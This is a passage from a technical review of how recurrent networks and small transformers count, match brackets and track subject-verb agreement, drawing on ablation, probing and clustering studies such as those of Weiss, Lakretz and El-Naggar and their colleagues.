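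The cell affects the prediction through $\tanh(c_t)$, which is 0, 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995 for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network can therefore distinguish zero from any other count, which is enough to predict the end of the string, but it can't distinguish 300 from 301. For the same reason, with the output gate open, a plot of $h_t$ would look almost flat from the third a onwards even if the cell counted perfectly.

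A GRU has no such cell. Its new state is an average of the old state and the candidate, and both lie between −1 and 1, so their average does too. If the update gate $z$ and the candidate $\tilde h$ stay the same during a run of a's, the state after $t$ of them is

$$h_t = \tilde h - (1-z)^t(\tilde h - h_0)$$

If $z=0.1$, the candidate is 1 and the state starts at 0, then the state reaches 0.995 after 50 a's, and all later a's together can add only 0.005. The candidate also depends on the old state, so a GRU can learn more evenly sized steps over a limited range. But it has to fit every count between −1 and 1, and the gates have to hold precise intermediate values. Weiss and colleagues mention that a GRU could instead divide a value by a constant at each a. Averaging can't multiply the value back up, so the GRU would need a second unit to count down.

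The plain RNN has the same limit because its tanh also keeps the state within a fixed range. With ReLU instead, it can count by using one unit for increments and another for decrements. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs of finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. It puts ReLU networks in the same class, but Weiss and colleagues group them with LSTMs, probably because they let a stored number grow without limit. On a real computer, 32-bit floating-point numbers stop representing every whole number at about 16.8 million, so even a perfect LSTM counter has a limit, though a very high one.

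Counters don't help a machine store the order of symbols. Weiss and colleagues show that no fixed number of counters is enough to recognise palindromes around a marked centre, such as `abxba`, if the machine reads each symbol once and must accept or reject the string when it ends.

### Plots of counting cells

Weiss and colleagues tested whether LSTMs and GRUs learn the counting solution when trained. They trained networks with 10 units to accept the strings of a language and reject others, using strings up to $n=100$ for $a^nb^n$ and $n=50$ for $a^nb^nc^n$.

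| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | Correct up to $n=256$ | Accepts one b too many above $n=38$; rejects correct strings above $n=198$ |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | Correct up to $n=100$; rejects correct strings above $n=120$ | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's; rejects correct strings above $n=63$ |

They then plotted all ten cells of the first LSTM over 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's. The plot clearly shows the cell state counting up through the a's and back down through the b's. In the LSTM for $a^nb^nc^n$, two cells count. The GRU plots are much harder to interpret. Some units of the $a^nb^n$ network may count within a limited range, but they become erratic at about the 1,750th symbol, and the network misclassifies strings far shorter than that.

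The LSTM misclassifies the plotted string, so a clean rise and fall in a cell's value doesn't show that the network counts correctly. Weiss and colleagues attribute the error to gates that aren't fully saturated. If a cell adds 0.99 at each a and subtracts 0.98 at each b, it is still at about 1 after 100 of each, and the network needs one more b to accept the string. This fits their observation that above $n=256$ the LSTM rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$. This match is better evidence that the network counts with this cell than the shape of the plot is, though nobody changed the cell's value to test it.

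The lengths in the table seem to come from one network per design and language. They agree with the equations, but retraining could well change the exact numbers.

### Counting by oscillation

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, also looked for a hidden unit whose activation rises with each $a$, and found none. They trained 20 plain recurrent networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 11. After two million symbols, four networks handled strings up to $n=12$ and another reached $n=18$. The rest had learned only that $a$'s come before $b$'s, which they could do by predicting that the symbol they had just read would repeat.

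In the best network, one of the two units jumped back and forth across a fixed point while the network read a's, coming closer each time. At the first b, this unit switched off and the other began to swing outwards from its own fixed point. When its swing was wide enough, the network predicted the start of a new string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

A simplified version with one number shows why this works. Let the deviation from the fixed point start at 1, multiply it by −0.5 at every a, and multiply it by −2 at every b. For `aaabbb`, the deviation goes

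$$1 \to -0.5 \to 0.25 \to -0.125 \to 0.25 \to -0.5 \to 1$$

In this example, each a multiplies the deviation from a fixed point by -0.5 and each b multiplies it by -2, so the deviation returns to its starting size after equal numbers of a's and b's. These two factors are the eigenvalues at the fixed points, and their product has to be 1, just as an LSTM's increment and decrement have to be equal. The change of sign isn't essential, since 0.5 and 2 would also work. Precision limits the method, because the deviation is only about a millionth after 20 a's. Wiles and Elman extended the real network's range to $n=85$ by making small changes to the recurrent weights by hand.

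Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) continued this work in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*. A later article, *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, describes their network as counting up and down, and extends the result to tasks in which the network also copies and stores counts. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) had already reported a small network that handled a simple kind of palindrome by counting, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*.

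"Without a counter" and "by counting" can describe the same mechanism. In the simplified version, the size of the deviation determines the count exactly, but the deviation alternates in sign, so a linear probe for the number of a's would do badly. A researcher who looked only for a steadily rising line in the plots would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the count.

The solution was also unstable. After three million symbols, none of the 20 networks was correct beyond $n=11$, and many that had generalised had gone back to the simpler rule. New groups of 20 networks gave much the same results. A plot made at two million symbols would therefore have shown a mechanism that further training removed.

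### Why trained counters drift

*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported that a single-unit LSTM can recognise Dyck-1 perfectly, but the paper used strings of at most 100 brackets. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, used the same set-up but tested much longer strings. They trained ten single-unit networks of each design on strings of 2 to 50 brackets, except for ReLU networks, where they trained 30 and kept the best ten because many learned nothing.

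| | Correct on strings of 52–100 brackets | Average position of first error in strings of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 917 |
| ReLU | 74.2% | 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | 473 |

No LSTM or GRU got a single string of 1,000 brackets entirely right, and only one ReLU network got any right, at 4%.

The position of the errors shows their cause. Given 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their count had reached zero too early. ReLU networks failed mostly at the end because some of the count was left over. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began because the size of their counting steps depended on the count.

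An imperfect forget gate can produce the LSTM's error. Suppose a cell adds or subtracts exactly 1 per bracket, but its forget gate is 0.999. After 20 opening brackets, it holds 19.8 and would return to zero after 19.6 closing brackets, which rounds to the right answer. After 500 opening brackets, it holds only 394 and returns to zero after 332 closing brackets. Training on short strings hardly penalises this error. El-Naggar and colleagues found that LSTMs with a lower validation loss tended to fail later, but the loss fell more and more slowly, and longer training never produced an LSTM that got a string of 1,000 right.

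For the simplest possible network, the conditions for exact counting can be proved. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, studied one linear unit that multiplies its old value by $U$ and adds $a$ at an opening bracket or $b$ at a closing one. It should be at zero exactly when the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones, in any order. They show that this happens if and only if $U=1$ and $a=-b$:

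1. After `()`, the unit must be at zero, so $b=-Ua$.
2. It must also be at zero after both `(())` and `()()`. Setting the two expressions equal gives $b-a=U(b-a)$, so either $U=1$ or $a=b$.
3. If $a=b$, step 1 gives $U=-1$. But then the unit would also be at zero after `((`, which is wrong. So $U=1$, and step 1 gives $b=-a$.

After training on strings of up to eight brackets, these units came close to meeting both conditions but met neither. One version of the task was to classify strings by whether they had more opening than closing brackets. Ten networks trained on this version classified all their training strings correctly, but their accuracy averaged 92.7% on strings of 50 brackets, and the worst scored 78.7%.

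Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that the usual loss doesn't favour the exact solution. More training or a better search might still find it. Lan and colleagues built a three-unit LSTM by hand, with weights large enough to saturate its gates. One cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the network gives the correct probabilities for $a^nb^n$ at any length. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the network with the lowest validation loss.

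The network was trained on strings with $n$ up to 21 and was correct up to $n=72$. At $n=73$, it started to accept strings with one b too few. In the plot of its cell state, one cell rises and falls as a counter should, but it doesn't quite reach 73 and ends slightly below zero. Lan and colleagues couldn't tell what the other two cells contribute.

This error doesn't raise the loss because strings long enough to expose it almost never occur in the training data. Each string continues with another a with probability 0.7, so the probability of drawing one with $n\ge 73$ is $0.7^{73}$, or about one in 200 billion. The hand-built and trained networks both had a cross-entropy of 0.358 to three digits. Another network, trained without early stopping, reached 0.357, although it got only about 65% of the predictable symbols right on strings up to $n=1{,}500$. It could beat the perfect hand-built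 network because the proportions in a finite sample of strings differ from the true probabilities, and a network can fit those differences.

Penalties on large weights make the problem worse, since the exact solution depends on large weights. Lan and colleagues propose minimising the description length instead, which is the total number of bits needed to write down the weights and encode the data. Simple weights such as 1 or 127 take fewer bits than finely tuned fractions. The hand-built network scored 3,920 on this measure, and the trained one scored 5,880. The hand-built network was also at the minimum of the region they plotted, though that region was only a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible weights.

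Gradient descent can't minimise this score directly, because the number of bits jumps as a weight changes. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary search instead. They found small networks for $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and other languages, and could often prove them correct for inputs of any length. So even if an RNN's architecture allows exact counting, the usual training objective may lead it to count only approximately.

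### Bounded nesting

Unlimited counting may be the wrong standard for natural language. People rarely nest clauses more than three deep, though the clauses can be long. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) therefore studies Dyck-$(k,m)$, a language with $k$ kinds of brackets in which at most $m$ brackets can be open at once. Matching brackets can still be any distance apart.

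This language needs only a finite number of states, one for each possible list of open brackets. With two kinds and three levels, there are $1+2+4+8=15$. An RNN could use a separate unit for each state, but with 100,000 kinds and three levels it would need about $10^{15}$ units. Hewitt and colleagues instead divide the hidden state into $m$ slots that work as a stack. An opening bracket goes on top, and a closing one removes the top entry. Each slot stores the kind of bracket in a compact code, so an LSTM needs only

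$$3m\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - m$$

units, or 150 in the same example. Their plain RNN needs twice as many. They also prove that no method can do much better. At full depth there are $k^m$ different lists, so $d$ units of $p$ bits each must satisfy $2^{dp}\ge k^m$.

These proofs show what a network can do with suitable weights. In a preliminary experiment, LSTMs of about the predicted sizes also generalised well after training on a finite sample, for a range of $k$ and $m$. This doesn't show that the trained LSTMs use a stack, since other arrangements could give the same predictions.

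Plots are also more ambiguous when nesting depth is limited, as in the LSTMVis example with four levels, because a network can treat each depth as a separate case instead of counting.

### Clusters as the states of an automaton

If a small automaton can recognize a language, the hidden states of a network trained on that language may form one cluster per automaton state, and a plot of the clusters could be read as a diagram of the automaton. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested this on 1,350 networks, including plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. They trained the networks on languages whose smallest automaton they knew, then ran each network and its automaton on the same strings and labelled every hidden state with the automaton's current state.

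Researchers tested whether linear classifiers could separate the labelled groups of hidden states, and whether four standard clustering methods could find the groups without the labels. Clustering is the harder test because it isn't fitted to the labels. A good cluster contains hidden states from only one state of the automaton. In most cases the clusters met this standard, and the classifiers could separate the hidden states of well-trained networks. Earlier researchers were more sceptical. In one study, the clusters became unstable on longer strings. In another, researchers warned that grouping states loses information that a network may need later.

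A network can also have more clusters of hidden states than the automaton has states. When Muškardin and colleagues built networks by hand from automata, the hidden states formed a cluster for each combination of automaton state and latest symbol. The number of clusters in a plot can therefore be an overestimate of how much a network has to store.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, tested whether a network's hidden state stays within its clusters. They trained plain RNNs with 20 units and added random noise to each unit's input before the tanh. Noise changes a unit's output much less near −1 or +1 than near the middle of its range, so training pushed the active units to those extremes.

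One of Oliva and Lago-Fernández's languages forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's. On this language, the network had four active units and eight clusters, and each symbol led from any given cluster to exactly one cluster. Merging the clusters that behaved identically left five states, which formed the smallest automaton for the language. They also obtained the smallest automaton for every other task they tried.

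Two further tests support the automaton as a description of how the network works:

- On strings of a million symbols, 10,000 times longer than any in training, the networks kept an accuracy of 100%. A standard LSTM began to fail at about 300,000 symbols. It failed much sooner on a language in which the network has to remember the first symbol until the end.
- When they moved the hidden state away from a cluster at random, it returned to the expected clusters within a few symbols.

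Clusters and counters differ mainly in what happens to small errors. A saturated unit shrinks them at every step, so a network can hold one of a few states over any distance. A counter needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which preserves errors along with the count. The errors then add up, as they did in the LSTMs that El-Naggar and colleagues tested.

The networks in this study were trained with noise to encourage clustering, and their languages needed only a handful of states. Clusters are less useful when a language has several kinds of bracket. With 20 kinds nested ten deep, there are about $10^{13}$ possible lists of open brackets, too many for a plot to show a cluster for each. The kind of stack Hewitt and colleagues describe would need 140 LSTM units, and a researcher would have to look for its separate slots instead.

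### A transformer that stores more than the count

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) examines what a small transformer stores about brackets of one kind. Most of the 192 tokens in each training text were random symbols, with the 20 brackets of a balanced string scattered among them in order. The natural summary of such a string partway through is the number of brackets still open.

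After training, they grouped the model's hidden states by this number, and between 58% and 84% of the variation remained within the groups, depending on the layer. When they grouped the states by the entire sequence of brackets so far, only 2% to 4% remained. They conclude that the model keeps the whole sequence instead of compressing it to a count.

They also projected the final layer onto two dimensions. After seven brackets, there are 35 possible prefixes but only four possible counts, and the plot shows 35 separate clusters. The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection was part of a probe trained to tell the prefixes apart. However, the probe identified prefixes in new texts with 98.6% accuracy, which shows that the hidden states contain the prefix. The measurements of variation didn't use the projection, so they are better evidence that the prefix accounts for most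 of what the model stores. Because the prefix determines the count, grouping by prefix must leave less variation than grouping by count, but the difference is very large.

The model may not need to remember the prefix. There are 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets. If a model saw all of them equally often, it could make the best possible prediction from the number of unclosed brackets and the number of brackets so far, because the number of ways to complete the string depends only on these. If it saw only a small selection, remembering the prefix would help it recognise which string it was reading, but this would help with memorising strings, not with matching brackets.

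The result also doesn't carry over directly to recurrent networks. A transformer can look up every earlier bracket, so it has less need to compress them, although Elman's recurrent network also kept distinctions that its task didn't require. The count could also explain little of the variation in the hidden states but still determine the predictions. Yan and colleagues changed the hidden states to test other tasks, but only measured them for the bracket task. A direct test would replace the hidden state after `(())(` with the one after `()()(`. Both prefixes contain five brackets and leave one open, so if the model relies on the count, its predictions should stay the same.

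## Subject-verb agreement across intervening words

Subject-verb agreement is the closest thing in ordinary English to matching brackets. Researchers can use a model's predictions alone to test whether it has kept track of the subject's number. In one LSTM trained on Wikipedia, they have also traced the correct predictions to a few units.

### Comparing two verb forms

The test gives the model a sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the two verb forms. The model is right if

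$$p(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet}) > p(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys to the cabinet})$$

The model only has to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so both can be unlikely. Linguists call a noun between the subject and the verb an attractor if its number differs from the subject's. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, but a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gets every sentence wrong in which that noun is an attractor. Accuracy well below 50% on such sentences therefore suggests that the model is using a wrong rule, not just missing information.

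Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia. They first trained a 50-unit LSTM directly on predicting whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong only 0.83% of the time. But an LSTM given only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong only 4.2% of the time, so most sentences hardly test grammar.

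With no nouns between the subject and the verb, the LSTM's accuracy barely fell as the distance grew to 15 words. Attractors had a larger effect, with the error rate rising from 4.1% with one attractor to 17.6% with four. The nouns-only version reached 84% with four. The LSTM also relied heavily on small grammatical words. When a relative clause contained one attractor, the error rate was 9.9% if a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% if no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

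A language model of the same size, trained only to predict the next word, did much worse. It was wrong 6.78% of the time overall and fell below chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google language model with more than 300 times as many units. It was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, while the small model was wrong on 32.6% of the same sentences. With four attractors, the Google model did worse than always choosing the singular. They concluded that an LSTM doesn't learn agreement from predicting the next word and needs more direct training.

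### Nonsense sentences

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained language models on Wikipedia text and searched more carefully for good settings. Their best English model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, far outperformed the Google model on Linzen and colleagues' sentences, which had up to four attractors, and came close to the network trained directly on verb number. Gulordava and colleagues credit careful tuning, but they didn't establish which differences mattered.

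In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark", a model could choose "bark" because dogs bark and parks don't. To remove such clues from meaning, Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) gives "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy" as a possible result, which has the same structure as the original.

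In their test set, at least three words separate the two agreeing words, and each original sentence comes with nine nonsense versions. The set also includes other kinds of number agreement, such as between two verbs joined by "and". For comparison, they trained LSTMs that saw only five words at a time.

| Accuracy (%) | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word LSTM, original | 81.8 | 70.2 | 90.9 | 91.5 |
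| Five-word LSTM, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| Full LSTM, original | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Full LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

The full LSTM stayed well above chance on nonsense sentences in all four languages. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, takes this as evidence that word prediction alone can teach a network a substantial amount about long-distance agreement. The evidence for long memory is weaker in Hebrew and Russian, where the full LSTM beat the five-word LSTM by only about three points on nonsense sentences. Many of these sentences have only three or four words between the two that agree, so the first is inside the five-word window or barely outside it.

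The English average also combines two opposite changes. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement across an embedded clause fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when the sentences became nonsense. Accuracy on joined verbs rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the replacement words were less ambiguous than the originals. Meaning or familiar word combinations therefore seem to have helped a good deal with English subject-verb agreement. These figures are imprecise because there were only 41 original English sentences.

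People also find nonsense sentences harder. Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, two to three points above the LSTM in each case. Both the speakers and the LSTM did worse as the number of attractors rose from zero to two, especially on nonsense sentences.

### Two units that carry number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM on sets of sentences they wrote with a fixed structure, such as "The boy near the cars greets". They used 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then set each of the model's 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the test.

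Two second-layer units stood out: unit 776, which mattered only for plural subjects, and unit 988, which mattered only for singular ones. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
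| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Linzen and colleagues' sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

No other ablation consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on sentences with an attractor. Lakretz and colleagues needed their constructed sentences to find the singular unit, because they would have found only the plural unit with the Wikipedia sentences alone.

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the two units only after that, and the gates behaved much as the LSTM equations would require. When the model reads a subject with the number that the unit tracks, the input gate opens and the cell takes on a clearly negative value. Until the verb, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so an attractor can't overwrite the stored number. The input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject, however. They speculate that this helps with compounds such as "conservation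 refugees", where the second noun determines the number.

The output weights support the same account as the ablations and the gates. Each unit's weights to singular verbs and to plural verbs form two separate groups, with the signs needed to favour the correct form.

The model still got "The boys greet" right without these units because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from all the remaining units as the model read the subject, then applied it to later words in sentences with an attractor. The classifier worked for a few words, but at the attractor it began to predict the opposite number, because the remaining units had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun. The team identified ten such short-range units. Ablating them together hurt performance on the easy sentences more than ablating random groups of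 ten did.

### The unit that follows the clause

A number unit has to hold its value until the right verb arrives, so something must control its gates. To find out what, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression on all the units to predict how many phrases were open at each word. They chose sentences in which this depth varied independently of word position, which avoids the ambiguity in Elman's plots of nested clauses. The regression explained 85% of the variation. It gave unusually large weights to a small group of units, and ablating the whole group reduced accuracy on most of the sentence sets with an attractor.

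They then plotted these units and noticed unit 1150. Its activation rises between the subject and its verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates the two. Its connections to the number units are among the most extreme in the network, strongly positive to their forget gates and strongly negative to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored information and block input from new nouns.

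The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. When Lakretz and colleagues ablated each of the 1,300 units individually, removing unit 1150 didn't consistently reduce accuracy to chance. Other units may share its function. The team doesn't report a direct test, which would change only unit 1150 in the middle of a sentence and check whether this affected the number units' gates.

### Looking first or ablating first

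Ablation identified the number units, which were then plotted. A regression followed by a plot identified the syntax unit. Plots alone may therefore not be enough to find such units.

Plots alone would probably have suggested the wrong units. At least 12 units in the second layer distinguish singular from plural, and on short sentences they would all look like number units. Only sentences with an attractor show which two of them matter for long-distance agreement. Both store their grammatical number as a negative value, so a search for high activations, like the one in LSTMVis, could easily miss them.

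Linzen and colleagues had earlier plotted the activations of all 50 units in an LSTM trained to predict verb number, using phrases such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". One unit tracked the number of "toys" in the first phrase, but in the second it reset at "that" and then tracked the number of "boy", whose verb was due next. In a longer phrase, the effect of "that" faded and the network made the wrong prediction. This is a good reason to suspect the unit, but without an ablation we can't tell whether it caused the error.

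Ablating units one at a time misses information that several units share. Lakretz and colleagues didn't find the short-range units or unit 1150 this way. A sensible procedure is to use ablation to find units that affect the prediction, then use plots to work out how. If a plot suggests that another unit matters, as happened with unit 1150, that unit needs its own test.

In "The boys near the car greet", the subject is the first noun, so a unit that stored the number of the first noun would produce the same results. The behaviour of unit 1150 counts against this simpler explanation, but sentences with two subjects are a better test.

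### Two subjects at once

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) first checked whether the mechanism appears in other networks. They took Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM and trained 19 more that differed only in their initial weights. In 19 of the 20, the most important unit had the same pattern of gates and cell state. Seven of those 19 stored singular and plural in one unit, as positive and negative values, whereas the English model used two units.

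With a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing two units lowered accuracy to chance on average. Removing more lowered it to about 10%, because the networks then chose the singular verb almost every time.

A mechanism this small suggests a specific failure. If the number units are holding the number of one subject, they have no room for a second. Short-range units can help if the second subject is right next to its verb, but not if another noun comes in between. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four kinds of Italian sentence, translated here:

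| | Second subject next to its verb | Noun in between |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

They correctly predicted that the model would fail only on the inner verb of the longest type, "loves". The model made almost no errors when one clause followed the other. In nested sentences, it was better than chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb when that came directly after its subject. On the inner verb of the longest type, it was worse than chance if the two subjects differed in number. The plots suggest that the main number unit was still holding the number of "son" when "loves" was due, which made the wrong form more likely.

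The plots also rule out the first-noun explanation for this unit. In "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the unit returned to about zero after "says" and then stored the number of "friend".

The team then tested 61 Italian psychology students, who read sentences word by word and reported errors in them. Like the model, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, although the outer subject and verb are further apart. But on the hardest inner verb they stayed slightly above chance (p = 0.028). The results did not confirm the second prediction, that an extra noun before the inner verb would significantly increase the errors caused by a mismatch between the subjects.

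Comparing the model's and the students' scores with chance is a little unfair, because the model had to choose between two verb forms, whereas the students had to notice a mistake. A student who accepted every doubtful sentence would miss more than half of the mistakes without following any wrong rule. It is therefore safer to compare the order of difficulty than the distance from chance.

Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may differ from the model only in degree, managing two long dependencies at once but not three, though they didn't test three. It's unclear whether the model's limit comes from the LSTM architecture or the training text. In a related study, they trained networks on artificial sentences nested up to five levels deep, and those networks failed only at greater depths. An LSTM can apparently learn to store more than one number if its training text requires it often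 enough.

### Correcting the number while the model reads

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, had already used the same English LSTM to study when agreement goes wrong. They trained probes to predict from the hidden state whether the verb was singular or plural. In the second layer, probes on the cell state averaged 91% accuracy on sentences that the model got right and 65% on sentences that it got wrong.

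They also trained a separate probe at each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly elsewhere, but those trained at the words in between worked at one another's positions. The model therefore seems to represent number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way from there until the verb. This fits the later discovery of separate short-range and long-range units.

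In the sentences that the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared. The attractor then made the problem worse, and the probes' accuracy fell below chance.

To test whether this early information matters, Giulianelli and colleagues slightly adjusted the hidden and cell states of both layers just after the model had processed the subject, moving the probes' outputs towards the correct grammatical number. The model then processed the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on Gulordava and colleagues' original English sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense versions. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". With the adjustment, "suggests" was clearly more probable. The probabilities of the words between the subject and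 the verb hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect, but the percentages make the effect look larger than it is. With 41 original sentences, 7.3 points is a net gain of three sentences. The result for nonsense sentences is more reliable, at 18 of 369, though these are variations on the same 41 sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report the effect of equally large changes in random directions. The method can be used to test an explanation, but it needs the right answer in advance, so it can't correct a model in ordinary use.

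This seems to conflict with Lakretz and colleagues' finding that the long-range units almost always had the right number, even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suspected interference from the short-range units. One possible reason for the difference is the choice of sentences. Lakretz and colleagues used a short list of nouns with an obvious number, while Giulianelli and colleagues took their probe sentences from Wikipedia. Linzen and colleagues found model errors on Wikipedia sentences where the subject's number was unclear, as in "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy". In such cases, the model could get the number wrong at the subject and carry the mistake to the verb.

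### How coarse distant context is

Other evidence suggests that LSTMs retain little grammatical detail over long distances. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) altered the earlier text given to a trained three-layer LSTM and measured how much its loss rose on news articles and Wikipedia.

The model used about 200 tokens of context, since removing anything earlier made almost no difference. Shuffling the words within a 20-token stretch mattered much less once that stretch was more than 20 tokens back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect, but replacing those words with random text still made its predictions worse. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the model retains only the rough topic of distant text.

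A model can't get agreement right from a rough topic alone, since "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets" are about the same things. However, the agreement results and Khandelwal and colleagues' results cover different distances. Gulordava and colleagues' sentences averaged about four words between the agreeing words, and Linzen and colleagues used only sentences shorter than 50 words. Nearly all of these dependencies fall within the range where Khandelwal and colleagues found that word order still matters. In the agreement studies, "long-distance" means that other nouns separate the agreeing words within a sentence.

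A model could also fail at agreement with little effect on its average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand is a verb with a distant subject, and shuffling lowers the probability of the correct verb form from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss would rise by only 0.0022, and perplexity by about 0.2%. Khandelwal and colleagues treated differences of 1% to 2% as negligible when they measured how much context the model used. To test whether an LSTM can remember a subject's number across 100 words, researchers would have to score the verbs separately, as Karpathy and colleagues did with closing braces.

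### Agreement in current models

Large transformers have mostly replaced LSTMs in this research. They handle ordinary agreement well, but attractors still affect them. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested recent transformers on sentences such as "The slogan on the posters were". In all of them, the correct verb form had lower surprisal than the wrong one. But a plural noun after a singular subject lowered the wrong plural verb's surprisal by an estimated 2.4 bits, making it about five times as probable. The study left out LSTMs because it wasn't clear that comparing them with much larger transformers would be meaningful.

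Results on nested sentences have changed with newer models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which transformers did much worse once a three-word phrase separated the inner subject from its verb, even though a transformer can look back at both subjects. The Italian LSTM failed on the same construction. In another test the paper reports, a large model outperformed people on almost all nested structures, and improved further with eight examples in its prompt. The Italian students also had practice sentences and feedback on every answer, so the examples don't necessarily give the model an unfair advantage.

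People find these sentences very hard, so a model can outperform them without having learned a general rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models still seem to struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find difficult, and suggests that the models may rely on more specific patterns or surface cues rather than a general rule.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven current open-weight language models for the units that responded most strongly to each of 67 English grammatical patterns. They report that these units causally support the models' performance on grammar. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between "these" and its noun, involved overlapping sets of units. Lakretz and colleagues' Italian LSTM, by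 contrast, had developed separate mechanisms for number and gender.

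## Inductive bias before training and across training runs

The evidence about agreement came from trained networks. Hidden states also have some structure before training, which comes from the network's design and initial weights. This architectural bias is the only part of a network's inductive bias that a plot can show directly. Finding out which rules a design tends to learn requires training many networks.

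### Clusters in untrained networks

In the early 1990s, researchers often sorted a network's hidden states into clusters and treated each cluster as something the network had learned to remember. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, found a surprising amount of clustering even in networks with random weights. He attributed it to the update, which shrinks the volume of possible hidden states at every step, and concluded that cluster analysis gives no useful insight into how a recurrent network processes its task.

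Ten years later, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that these clusters can nevertheless make good predictions. Their method has five steps:

1. Give a plain recurrent network small random weights and leave them fixed.
2. Run it over a training sequence and save the hidden state after every symbol.
3. Sort the saved states into at most 300 clusters.
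4. For each cluster, count which symbols came next.
5. On a new sequence, find the cluster of the current hidden state and predict from its counts.

The clusters and counts depend on the training sequence, but the network's own weights learn nothing from it.

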